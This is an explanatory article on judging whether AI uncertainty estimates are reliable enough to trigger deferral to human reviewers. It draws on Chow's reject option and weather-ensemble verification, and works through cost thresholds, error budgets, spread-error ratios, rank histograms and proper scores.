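# Judging whether AI uncertainty estimates are reliable enough to trigger deferral to humans

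## What a deferral rule needs from an uncertainty estimate

Deferral means letting an AI system handle the cases it will probably get right and passing the rest to a person. Engineers also call it escalation, referral or the reject option. A deferral rule needs a number for each case that tracks how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong. AI systems can produce such numbers in several ways, but no method deserves trust until someone has compared its numbers with actual outcomes.

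*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple example of a deferral rule, tested on vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). The models received single slices from brain MRI scans, some from patients treated for glioma, a brain tumour, and some from healthy volunteers. For each slice, the model had to say whether the slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The answer stands if the confidence reaches a set threshold, and otherwise the slice goes to a clinician. A response with no readable answer, or with the answer "unsure", also counts as deferred.

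A deferral rule compares the uncertainty signal for each answer with a threshold to decide whether the system acts or defers to a human. The rule isn't specific to medicine, and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the same one for agents built on language models, with tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. The paper points out that an agent faces this choice even if nobody designed a rule for it, because every tool call or committed change is also a decision not to ask. Always asking would save nobody any work, but an agent that never asks repeats its errors at scale.

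Two numbers describe how well a gate performs. The acceptance rate is the share of cases the AI handles without deferral, and the accepted-case error rate is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate, but whether it also lowers the accepted-case error rate depends on the signal. The deployer typically sets an error budget, which is the highest accepted-case error rate it will tolerate, and wants the AI to handle as many cases as possible within it.

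### Three kinds of signal

Neural networks start training from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data end up slightly different. They usually agree where the data determine the answer, but diverge where examples are scarce. A deep ensemble uses this disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Engineers train several networks separately and run all of them on each case. For numerical answers, they usually measure disagreement by the spread, meaning the standard deviation of the networks' answers. But the networks share their training data and often their design, so they can all make the same mistake, in which case the estimated uncertainty is low even though the answer is wrong.

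Training a large language model several times is usually too expensive, but a single model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each word or word fragment at random from a probability distribution. Sample agreement is the share of those answers that have the same meaning. A person or program has to decide that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer. All the answers come from one set of weights, so sample agreement measures how much that model's answers vary, and a model that learned a firm misconception in training can repeat it every time. The method also requires several outputs per case and random draws. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues ran their models in a mode that always takes the most probable next word, which leaves no variation to measure.

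The third kind of signal is stated confidence, the number or phrase that a language model writes alongside its answer. It requires no extra runs or access to the model's internals, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that it is what a clinician sees on the screen. Unlike spread and sample agreement, which are measurements of the models' behaviour, stated confidence is more text from the process that produced the answer. Nothing in that process guarantees that answers marked "90" are right 90% of the time.

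### Wrong size and wrong ranking

If a model assigns 95% confidence to a large batch of answers and only 75% are right, its stated uncertainty is too small and the model is overconfident. The equivalent problem in an ensemble is underdispersion, where the members' predictions vary too little given the size of their errors. A model can also be underconfident, meaning it is right more often than it predicts. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that answers marked 75% are right three times in four.

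Ranking, the ability of the signal to give wrong answers more uncertainty than right ones, is separate from calibration. A model that is right in 80% of cases and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to defer, because any threshold accepts all of them or defers all of them. Conversely, suppose a model assigns 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones. The 97% is far too high for answers that are always wrong, yet a threshold of 98% would defer every wrong answer and accept every right one.

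The harm each failure does depends on how the threshold was chosen. Some thresholds come from reasoning about probabilities. A hospital might decide that a missed tumour is so much worse than an unnecessary second reading that it will accept only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right, and set the threshold at 95%. This treats the model's stated confidence as the true probability, so miscalibration does direct harm. With the overconfident model above, the hospital expects at most one error in twenty among the answers marked 95% and gets one in four. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount. An overconfident model acts on cases it should have deferred, and an underconfident one defers cases it could have handled.

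A deployer can also set the threshold by running the AI on past cases with known answers, sorting them by the uncertainty estimate, and picking the cutoff that lets the most cases through within the error budget. Or, if reviewers have time for only a tenth of the day's cases, the system can send them the least certain tenth. Both methods work the same whether the cutoff is 95 or 60, so estimates that are too high or too low overall do no harm, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

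Poor ranking hurts both kinds of threshold. If wrong answers look as certain as right ones, a stricter threshold defers both in the same proportion, so reviewers get more work and the accepted cases contain the same share of errors. A calibrated signal still fails safely at a face-value threshold. For example, a calibrated model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer never reaches a 95% threshold, so every case goes to the clinician.

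Scores of the wrong size are also easier to repair than scores that rank cases wrongly. If answers marked 95 are right 75% of the time, the deployer can relabel them 75. But as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, relabelling that preserves the ranking cannot change how many cases a gate can accept at a given error rate. Improving the ranking requires new information about the cases.

### Origins in character recognition and weather forecasting

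This kind of deferral rule dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow worked out when the machine should reject a character instead of guessing. The main concern was undetected errors. In a second paper in 1970, Chow, by then at IBM, wrote that rejected patterns go for exceptional handling, "such as rescan or manual inspection". Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

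Chow's rule computes the probability of each candidate character, given the electrical signal, and rejects the reading if the highest probability falls below a threshold. No other rule rejects fewer characters at the same error rate. The 1970 paper notes that the rule also rejects some readings that would have been correct, so preventing one error usually takes more than one reject.

The proof that Chow's rule is optimal assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. That was already doubtful in 1957, when Chow conceded that realistic figures for the noise are hard to get, and it is much more doubtful for a neural network, which supplies only its own estimate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) links the renewed interest in Chow's idea to the use of machine learning where the stakes are high, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021)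 describes deferral to a human expert as one use for it. But the rule's optimality is no evidence of how good its inputs are.

Weather forecasters have worked for decades on predicting when their forecasts will be unreliable. Palmer (2018), who took part in this work, describes it in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts). How fast a small error grows depends on the initial state of the atmosphere, so a system whose forecasts are useful on average will occasionally be badly wrong. The Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes concluded that "no forecast is complete without a forecast of the forecast skill". Palmer thought that a warning of low skill would be of limited value on its own. In October 1987, a storm with hurricane-force gusts hit southern England after a forecast of a fairly benign day. People warned only that the forecast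 was unreliable would still not have known to expect a storm.

The alternative was to run the forecasting model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the whole set of forecasts, called an ensemble, to estimate both the uncertainty and the possible outcomes. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, began doing this for the month ahead in November 1985. It used seven forecasts, each starting from an analysis of the atmosphere twelve hours after the previous one. Palmer believes it was the first real-time system of its kind.

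Forecasters also agree that such an ensemble is reliable when the truth looks like one more member. Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, explains that users want the ensemble to be as narrow as possible, but that a narrow ensemble makes sense only if the truth lies inside it. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, define reliability more strictly as exchangeability, meaning that swapping the truth with any member leaves the joint statistics of the truth and the members unchanged.

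The reliability of uncertainty estimates can only be judged over many forecasts. Each day's weather happens only once, so a single outcome cannot show whether that day's ensemble had the right spread. Forecasters have to pool many days, usually by comparing spread with error, a check that Dirkson and Buehner consider necessary but insufficient. Similarly, one wrong answer marked 95% doesn't show that a language model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model should get one in twenty such answers wrong.

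Forecasters also learned early that ensemble spread tends to be too small. Tony Hollingsworth, longtime head of research at ECMWF, added random noise to the starting conditions and found that the forecasting model damped the noise instead of amplifying it. Palmer writes that such underdispersion has been a persistent problem in ensemble forecasting ever since.

### Doubt that more knowledge can remove

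An uncertainty estimate can have the right size and rank cases correctly, yet still send people cases they cannot help with. In one task, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had models predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, using details such as how far ahead the guest had booked and how many special requests the guest had made. A person who reads the same record does not know either. Part of the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and is called irreducible or aleatory. With an unusual scan, by contrast, a network's prediction may be uncertain because it trained on few similar scans, while an experienced radiologist has seen many. This is reducible or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

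Hendrickx and colleagues similarly distinguish two reasons to reject a case. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot learn the correct relation between inputs and answer, even for cases like those in its training data. More training data may not help, since the classes may overlap on the available inputs, or the model may be too simple to express the true relation. A richer model would fix the second problem, so their distinction does not exactly match the one between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke, someone designed the input to mislead the model, or conditions have changed since training.

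Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023) explain in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications* that mathematicians call uncertainty "irreducible" only when it comes from real randomness. Machine-learning researchers often apply the term to all the uncertainty in the dataset at hand, including measurement error and missing variables. In the machine-learning sense, adding an input variable can reduce the "irreducible" uncertainty. It may also increase the reducible uncertainty, because the network must learn a more complicated relation from the same number of examples.

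In the MRI gate, each model sees one slice from one type of scan, which may not show a lesion that specialists outlined using several types. More training on such slices would not solve this, but a clinician who opens the rest of the study might resolve the case in seconds. Deferral decisions should therefore depend on whether the reviewer has information or skill that the AI lacks. Haynes and colleagues warn that many methods measure only the uncertainty in the data and omit the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A gate that uses such a method can let unfamiliar cases through with high confidence, and those are often the cases where a person would have helped most.

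### Reliable enough depends on the use

Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold, so an uncertainty estimate does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%, since the system acts in both cases. A signal that confuses 88% with 96% is good enough at that threshold, but at a threshold of 90% it lets through cases that should go to a person. A good average over the whole scale can hide this problem, and Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note that a well-calibrated score can fail at the threshold where the system decides whether to defer.

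The right threshold for deferral depends on how much harm an error does compared with the burden of a review. Chow remarked in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because someone would notice an asterisk in a sum of money. Rodwell leaves the decision to the users of a forecast, who each have their own costs and losses. The same signal may therefore work well for film recommendations, where a mistake does little harm, and be unfit for tumour diagnosis. The threshold also depends on the error rate the deployer can accept. If the AI is wrong in 15% of cases and the deployer can accept 20%, no deferral is needed to meet that limit. If the deployer can accept only one error in a thousand, the signal has to catch nearly every mistake, and the deployer needs thousands of cases with known answers to check that it does.

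The mix of cases also depends on where the model is used. Where tumours are rare, a larger share of its "tumour" answers are false alarms, even if it reads each kind of slice as well as before. A "tumour" answer with a stated confidence of 90 is then less likely to be right than it would be in a clinic full of glioma patients, so a threshold that kept within the error budget in that clinic may exceed it in a mostly healthy population.

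## Setting the threshold and the error budget

A deployer should decide what a deferral rule has to achieve before looking at how any signal performs. Someone who sees the results first can usually find a threshold or an error rate at which the system looks acceptable. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a framework for testing software that reads invoices and bank statements, which requires deployers to set their acceptance limits before they examine any test results.

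The requirement can be a penalty for each error and each review, a maximum error rate, or the number of cases reviewers can handle. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume throughout that the reviewer is always right, though deferral is less useful when reviewers make mistakes.

### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs c_l, mostly in the reviewer's time, a wrong action costs c_w, and a right action costs nothing. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Deferring costs c_l whatever the answer. The system should therefore act only when

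(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a review costs $5 and an error $100, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Acting on an answer with a 97% chance of being right costs $3 on average, which is less than a review, but at 90% it costs $10. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs no more than a review, the threshold is zero or below, so the system should never defer.

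DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that if the confidence is calibrated, 1 − c_l/c_w is the unique threshold that minimises expected cost. With a lower threshold, the system acts on some cases where a review would have had a lower expected cost, and with a higher one it defers some that it should have handled. Strictly, the threshold is unique only if some cases have a confidence close to it. For example, if no answer has a confidence between 0.93 and 0.97, every threshold in that gap leads to the same decisions.

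The second theorem shows that if the confidence is off by a constant amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. A model that is overconfident by 10 points reports 95% when its real chance of being right is 85%, so at a threshold of 0.95 it acts on cases it should defer. Acting on a case with an 85% chance of being right costs $15 on average, against $5 for a review, so the bias wastes $10. The waste falls to zero as the real chance rises to 95%, so it averages $5 per misjudged case if those cases are spread evenly between 85% and 95%. A bias of 5 points would halve both the number of misjudged cases and their average waste, cutting the total to a quarter.

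A model that is underconfident by 10 points never reports confidence above 90%, so it defers every answer, including those certain to be right. But a needless review wastes at most $5, while acting on an answer that is certain to be wrong wastes $95. Severe overconfidence is therefore more dangerous than underconfidence when errors cost far more than reviews.

A system needs more than one threshold if some errors are worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a model that used weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River was above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The paper treated missing a warm day as being as bad as 100 human reviews, and a false alarm as being as bad as three. With these weights, the system should act on a "safe" answer only if it has a 99% chance of being right, but 67% is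 enough for a "too warm" answer.

### Finding the costs

The cost of a review is usually easier to estimate than the cost of an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimates both for content moderation. It calculates the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly rate, and the cost of an error from the projected loss of business when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. A review costs about 64% as much as an error, so the cost rule gives a threshold of about 36%. A calibrated model's preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, so deferral would never save money on these estimates. But the error estimate covers only the company's losses. Including the harm to people who see a violent post that should have been removed would raise the threshold.

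People who use weather forecasts face a similar choice between paying for protection and risking a loss. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects studies of real decisions in which protection cost between 1% and 12.5% of the potential loss. The figure was 3% for raisin drying, 2–5% for orchards and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. If a human review cost a similar share of the loss from an error, the confidence thresholds for deferral would lie between 87.5% and 99%.

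Sometimes the two costs have no common unit, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives as a reason to look for other formulations. For example, it is hard to say how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal a missed tumour. Richardson's solution is to ask the decision-maker to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. A hospital could ask its clinicians whether they would rather read a scan themselves or accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is wrong, then repeat the question with 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. The chance at which they have no preference is the highest risk of error the system should accept, and finding it doesn't require converting a missed tumour into minutes. Richardson adds that people who fear a large loss will choose protection at lower probabilities than the average costs alone would justify.

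### Error budgets

A deployer can also set an error budget, which doesn't require assigning a value to the harm from each error. An error budget suits deployers that must meet an outside limit, such as a regulator's standard, a contract, or the error rate of the staff who did the work before.

Franc and colleagues prove that the cost rule, an error budget and a fixed acceptance rate all lead to the same kind of policy. The system accepts cases whose probability of error is below a cutoff, and may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cutoff. A signal that ranks cases well therefore works for all three. The cost rule gives the cutoff directly, but under an error budget or a fixed acceptance rate, it depends on the mix of cases.

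An error budget limits the average risk of the accepted cases, whereas the cost rule limits the risk of each one. Franc and colleagues show that the risk cutoff under a budget is never below the budget, so some accepted cases can be much riskier than the budget. Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of error on 800 cases and a 15% chance on another 200. If it handles all 1,000, it should make about 46 errors, or 4.6%, which is within a budget of 5%. But if a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, acting on each of the 200 harder cases costs $15 on average, $10 more than a review, which wastes $2,000 in total. With a budget of 1%, the system would defer every case, because even the easier ones exceed the budget, although acting on those would cost only $2 each on average. A deployer that can price its errors should therefore set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews.

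A single budget can also hide serious errors among trivial ones. In a financial document, a wrong letter in a paragraph matters much less than an amount of 12,500.00 that should be 1,250.00. Lonkar therefore sets separate limits for critical items such as amounts and account identifiers, and a good overall score cannot make up for breaking one of them. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how many more cases these limits would send to reviewers.

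The deployer must also specify the denominator of the error rate. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided where each new line of therapy began. In simulations, a method that learned from clinicians' earlier decisions reached a 5% error rate after clinicians had reviewed 44.6% of patients. To reach the same rate, clinicians had to review 62.2% of patients when they were chosen by the model's stated confidence, and 81.9% when they were chosen at random.

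But these error rates are shares of all patients, including those whose histories the clinicians had already corrected. As a share of unreviewed patients, the remaining errors are roughly 9%, 13% and 28%. Random review lowers the error rate over all cases because reviewers correct whatever they read, but on average it doesn't change the error rate among cases accepted without review. With enough reviewers, even a useless signal can therefore meet an error budget that covers all cases. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. The model initially misjudged 56 of 780 treatment changes, or about 7%, but a patient's history counted as wrong if it contained a single mistake.

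### When reviewers are scarce

If a team can read only 100 cases a day, the deployer may have to take that limit as fixed and minimize the number or total cost of errors in the unreviewed cases. Yu and colleagues show that the best policy ranks cases by expected saving, which is the chance of an error times its cost, minus the cost of a review. Reviewers work down from the top until they run out of time or the saving reaches zero. Because the most valuable reviews come first, each extra reviewer saves no more than the one before. The team's capacity should be an upper limit, not a quota, since a quota makes people review cases even when doing so costs more than it saves.

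When all errors cost the same, ranking answers by expected saving gives the same order as ranking them by probability of error. The river model's errors have different costs, so the two rankings differ. Acting on a "safe" answer with a 2% chance of error has an expected cost of two reviews, so checking it saves the cost of one review. Acting on a "too warm" answer with a 30% chance of error has an expected cost of only 0.9 of a review, so it is not worth checking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. In its benchmark, however, ranking by risk alone did almost as well at limiting exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of answers.

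A capacity limit doesn't limit errors, so it can conflict with an error budget. Suppose the system must defer 300 of each day's 1,000 cases to meet its error budget, but reviewers can take only 100. If the other 200 go through unreviewed, the system may exceed its budget, and if they wait, the backlog grows by 200 a day. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) points out that the classical theory assumes a fixed cost per deferral and an immediate answer from the human, whereas real moderation teams have queues.

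In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) count the delay to waiting cases as part of the burden of a review, so the burden is greater when the team is busy. In their mathematical model, the risk of error at which a draft becomes worth checking rises in proportion to this burden. In one calculation, making risky drafts more common raised this threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let riskier drafts through just when there were more of them. That may be the most efficient response to a full queue, but a deployer with a firm error budget cannot use it and needs either spare reviewers for days with many risky drafts or work that can wait.

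### What a signal must beat

Forecasters measure the value of a forecast by how much it saves compared with the best policy that needs no forecast. In their cost-loss model, which goes back to the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström in 1922 and which Allan Murphy studied from the 1960s, a user either pays C for protection or risks losing L. If bad weather comes on a fraction o of days, protecting every day costs C a day and never protecting costs o × L on average. The best fixed policy is the cheaper of the two. A user with perfect forecasts would pay for protection only on the bad days, at an average cost of o × C. Richardson defines the value of a forecast as

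V = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with the forecast) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect forecasts).

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and one that saves nothing has a value of 0. If the value is negative, ECMWF advises users to ignore the forecast and go back to the fixed policy. If the probabilities are reliable, users should pay for protection when the chance of bad weather exceeds C/L. This is the same as the cost rule, with an AI error corresponding to bad weather and a review to protection.

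A forecast's value depends on how much protection costs the user relative to the loss it would prevent. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users whose protection cost about 30% of the loss gained up to 40% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them, while those below 20% or above 60% gained nothing. Even an accurate forecast can have little value, such as one of blue sky over a desert (Leutbecher, 2024, *Ensemble Verification I*). Likewise, a deferral signal adds little if the AI is almost never wrong.

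For deferral, the fixed policies are to defer every case or none. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviews and errors again cost $5 and $100:

| Policy | Cases reviewed | Errors left | Accepted-case error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 0 | 80 | 8% | $8,000 |
| Always defer | 1,000 | 0 | no cases accepted | $5,000 |
| Random deferral | 300 | 56 | 8% | $7,100 |
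| Weak signal | 300 | 40 | 5.7% | $5,500 |
| Strong signal | 300 | 20 | 2.9% | $3,500 |
| Perfect signal | 80 | 0 | 0% | $400 |

Deferring on the weak signal catches half the errors and costs less than never deferring, but reviewing every case would cost even less. The weak signal's value is −0.11, compared with 0.33 for the strong signal. Random deferral always costs an amount between the costs of deferring nothing and deferring everything, so it can't beat the better of those two policies. It is a useful baseline when the team can review only 300 cases and so can't defer everything. The weak signal then saves $1,600 compared with picking the same number of cases at random.

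Yu and colleagues found signals that fail these comparisons, using simulated reviewers who were always right. One hand-built rule sent 74.8% of days to review and caught 93.2% of the model's errors, but its loss was equivalent to 1.244 reviews a day, compared with 1.0 for reviewing every day. Another had a loss of 0.814, compared with 0.596 for a fully automatic system that took the high loss from misses into account. "Never defer" should therefore mean the best automatic system available, not just the original model without reviewers. Chow's rule, applied to the model's own confidence, had the lowest loss of all these, at 0.416.

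Savings on past cases may not carry over to new ones. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that a threshold chosen from past performance can deliver less than expected if conditions change or the sample was too small. The deployer should therefore compare the signal with these baselines on cases that were not used to choose the threshold.

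## Checking whether the uncertainty has the right size

Suppose a hospital has ten neural networks measure the diameter of a tumour on each scan and uses their average. The average is almost never exactly right, so the hospital has to decide how large an error counts as wrong, say more than 5 mm. It can then estimate the chance of a wrong measurement from the spread of the ten results. If the spread implies that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2.1 mm, 1.7% of them exceed 5 mm. But if the real errors are twice as large as the spread implies, 23% do, and a gate that should accept at most a 5% chance of error lets these measurements through because it uses the 1.7% estimate. To check whether the spread matches the real errors, the hospital needs past scans for which it knows the true diameter.

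### Comparing spread with error

The tests are based on the idea that the truth should be exchangeable with the members. If someone shuffles the ten measurements together with the true diameter, a person who sees only the eleven numbers should pick out the true one no more than one time in eleven.

This determines how large the errors should be. Suppose that for a given scan, the n members and the truth are independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The squared distance between the truth and the centre of that distribution averages s². The mean of the members lies closer to the centre, at an average squared distance of s²/n, because the members' deviations partly cancel. The expected squared error of the mean is the sum of the two, s² + s²/n. Over many scans, this gives

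expected mean squared error of the ensemble mean = ((n + 1)/n) × mean ensemble variance.

The variance for each scan is the sum of the squared deviations from the ensemble mean, divided by n − 1. Dirkson and Buehner note that the relation holds if the draws are exchangeable, even if they are not independent. The spread-error ratio is the square root of the right-hand side, divided by the observed root-mean-square error.

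With ten members and a mean variance of 4, the mean squared error should be 1.1 × 4 = 4.4, or a root-mean-square error of about 2.1 mm. If the observed error is 4.2 mm, the ratio is 0.5. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so the hospital's interval extends 1.645 × 2.1, or about 3.5 mm. That is only 0.82 of the real standard deviation of 4.2 mm, so the interval contains the true diameter about 59% of the time.

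The analyst has to average the variances before taking the square root. If half the scans have a spread of 1 mm and half have 3 mm, the average spread is 2 mm, but the average variance is 5 mm², and its square root is 2.24 mm. Averaging the spreads would therefore make a sound ensemble look 11% too narrow. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI weather model, averages the variances, whereas the formula that Haynes and colleagues give averages the spreads, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. The divisor used for the variance also matters in small ensembles. With five members, dividing by n instead of n − 1 and omitting the factor (n + 1)/n turns a true ratio of 1 into 0.82.

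Errors in the reference data also make an ensemble look too narrow. If the "true" diameters have an error variance of 2, a sound ensemble's mean squared error will be 6.4 instead of 4.4, and its ratio will appear to be 0.83. To correct for this, Dirkson and Buehner subtract the reference error variance from the mean squared error. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2024) describes another solution, which is to add random noise with the same variance to the members before comparing them with the reference.

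Some ensembles cannot satisfy exchangeability because each network is trained to predict the average outcome for similar cases rather than to produce a draw from the possible outcomes. If individual outcomes vary widely around that average, the networks can agree closely and all be far from the truth.

### Building a rank histogram

A ratio of 1 shows only that two averages match. A rank histogram records where the truth falls among the members in each case. To build one, sort the members from lowest to highest, count how many lie below the truth, and add the case to the corresponding bin. Four members leave five possible positions:

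| Scan | Four measurements (mm) | True diameter (mm) | Members below the truth | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 13, 14, 17 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 20, 22, 23, 26 | 27 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 30, 33, 34, 35 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 15, 16, 18, 21 | 22 | 4 | 5 |

The bins now hold 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 cases, far too few to show anything. If the ensemble is sound, the truth is equally likely to land in any bin, so a histogram of 1,000 scans should be roughly flat, with about 200 in each bin.

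A U shape has too many cases in the end bins because the truth falls outside the range of the members too often, which usually means that the ensemble's spread is too small. A dome has too many cases in the middle and suggests that the spread is too large. A slope suggests bias. For example, if the networks tend to overestimate tumour size, the truth lands mostly in the low bins and the bars fall from left to right.

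Even a sound ensemble's predictions don't always span the true value. Ten predictions, sorted by size, divide the possible values into eleven bins that should each hold the true value equally often, so it should land in one of the two outer bins in 2/11 of cases, or 18%. With five members, it should do so in 33% of cases. The hospital's ensemble has a ratio of 0.5, which would put about 48% of cases in the outer bins if the distributions are normal.

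The bars also vary by chance. With 200 scans and eleven bins, each bin should hold about 18 cases, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a bin with 12 and another with 25 are not a concern. With few cases, it helps to merge neighbouring bins. Chance matters more when cases are related. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated forecasts and observations from the same process, in which each value depended partly on the one before. The forecasts had no bias, but one run still produced a histogram with a pronounced slope. Twenty runs together were consistent with a flat histogram. For real weather data, they estimated the chance variation by repeatedly resampling whole seasons instead of single days. A hospital with several scans per patient should similarly resample patients instead of single scans.

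Some systems output a full probability distribution instead of a set of members. The equivalent test for these systems uses the probability integral transform, which is the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. Haynes and colleagues explain that its histogram should also be flat, and that its shapes have the same interpretations.

### Scoring intervals and distributions

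A system may also state a range, such as "14 to 20 mm, with 90% confidence". Interval coverage is the fraction of stated intervals that contain the true value, and for 90% intervals it should be close to 90%. With 200 independent cases, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so coverage of 87% is weak evidence of a fault, while 59% is conclusive.

Coverage takes no account of width. A system could state an absurdly wide interval nine times in ten and an absurdly narrow one the rest of the time, and still achieve 90%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should make their distributions as concentrated as possible, subject to calibration. The Winkler interval score, named after the statistician Robert Winkler, combines the two aims. For an interval from l to u with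 a nominal coverage of 1 − α, the score is

W = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth lies outside).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each millimetre by which the interval misses the true value adds 20 to the score. An interval from 14 to 20 mm scores 6 if the tumour measures 17 mm and 26 if it measures 21 mm. A wider interval from 12 to 22 mm scores 10 both times. If the narrow interval misses by 1 mm in one case out of ten, it averages 8 and is the better choice, but if it does so in three out of ten, it averages 12. If errors are normally distributed, the hospital's ensemble, with intervals half as wide as they should be, would average about 26, while intervals of the right width would average about 17.

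The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution instead of one interval. If F(x) is the predicted probability that the answer is at most x, and y is the truth, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 when the truth is at most x and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this becomes

CRPS = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2n²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the members' average distance from the truth, and the second, which is subtracted, increases with the distance between members. Suppose three networks measure 10, 12 and 14 mm. If the truth is 13 mm, the first term is 1.67 mm and the second is 0.89 mm, so the score is 0.78 mm. Three networks that all measured 12 mm would score 1 mm. But if the truth is 12 mm, the first ensemble scores 0.44 mm and the second scores 0, so disagreement improves the score only when the average is wrong. Leutbecher recommends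 dividing the second sum by 2n(n − 1) to compare ensembles of different sizes, which gives a score called the fair CRPS.

The Winkler score and the CRPS are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution. Under some other scores, a forecaster can do better by misstating it. In Leutbecher's example, an event has a 40% chance, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Stating 40% gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while stating 0% gives 0.40. A team that selected its models by such a score would favour overconfident ones.

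A good CRPS doesn't prove that the uncertainty has the right size, because the score also rewards accuracy. Gneiting and colleagues simulate daily outcomes that vary around a centre with a variance of 1, and the centre itself varies from day to day, also with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows each day's centre and states the right spread has an expected CRPS of 0.56. Halving the stated standard deviation worsens the score only to 0.61. A forecaster who ignores the day's information and always states the long-run distribution is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.80. The overconfident forecaster therefore gets a better CRPS than this calibrated one. That may be the right ranking for choosing between the two, but a deployer who relies on the stated spread still needs the ratio or the histogram.

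### Faults that cancel out

Bias can also make the ratio and the histogram misleading. The hospital's ratio of 0.5 could come from an ensemble that has exactly the right spread but a constant upward bias of 3.6 mm, since 3.6² added to 4.4 gives roughly the observed mean squared error. Widening the spread would fix the ratio but leave the bias in place, whereas subtracting 3.6 mm from each measurement would fix both. The slope of the rank histogram would reveal this bias. But if one scanner makes tumours look 3.6 mm too large and another makes them look 3.6 mm too small, the average bias is zero and the histogram is U-shaped. Hamill (2001) warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U shape can be a sign of such conditional bias as well as of too little spread.

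Hamill also showed that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues tested a version of his example in the simulation described above. A master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. One student's average is half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third has the right average but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. Over 10,000 forecasts, the histogram looked flat, although every forecast was faulty. The two biased students' forecasts put too many outcomes at the ends of the histogram and the third student's put too many in the middle, so the faults cancel almost exactly. The overall spread-error ratio is 1.03, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

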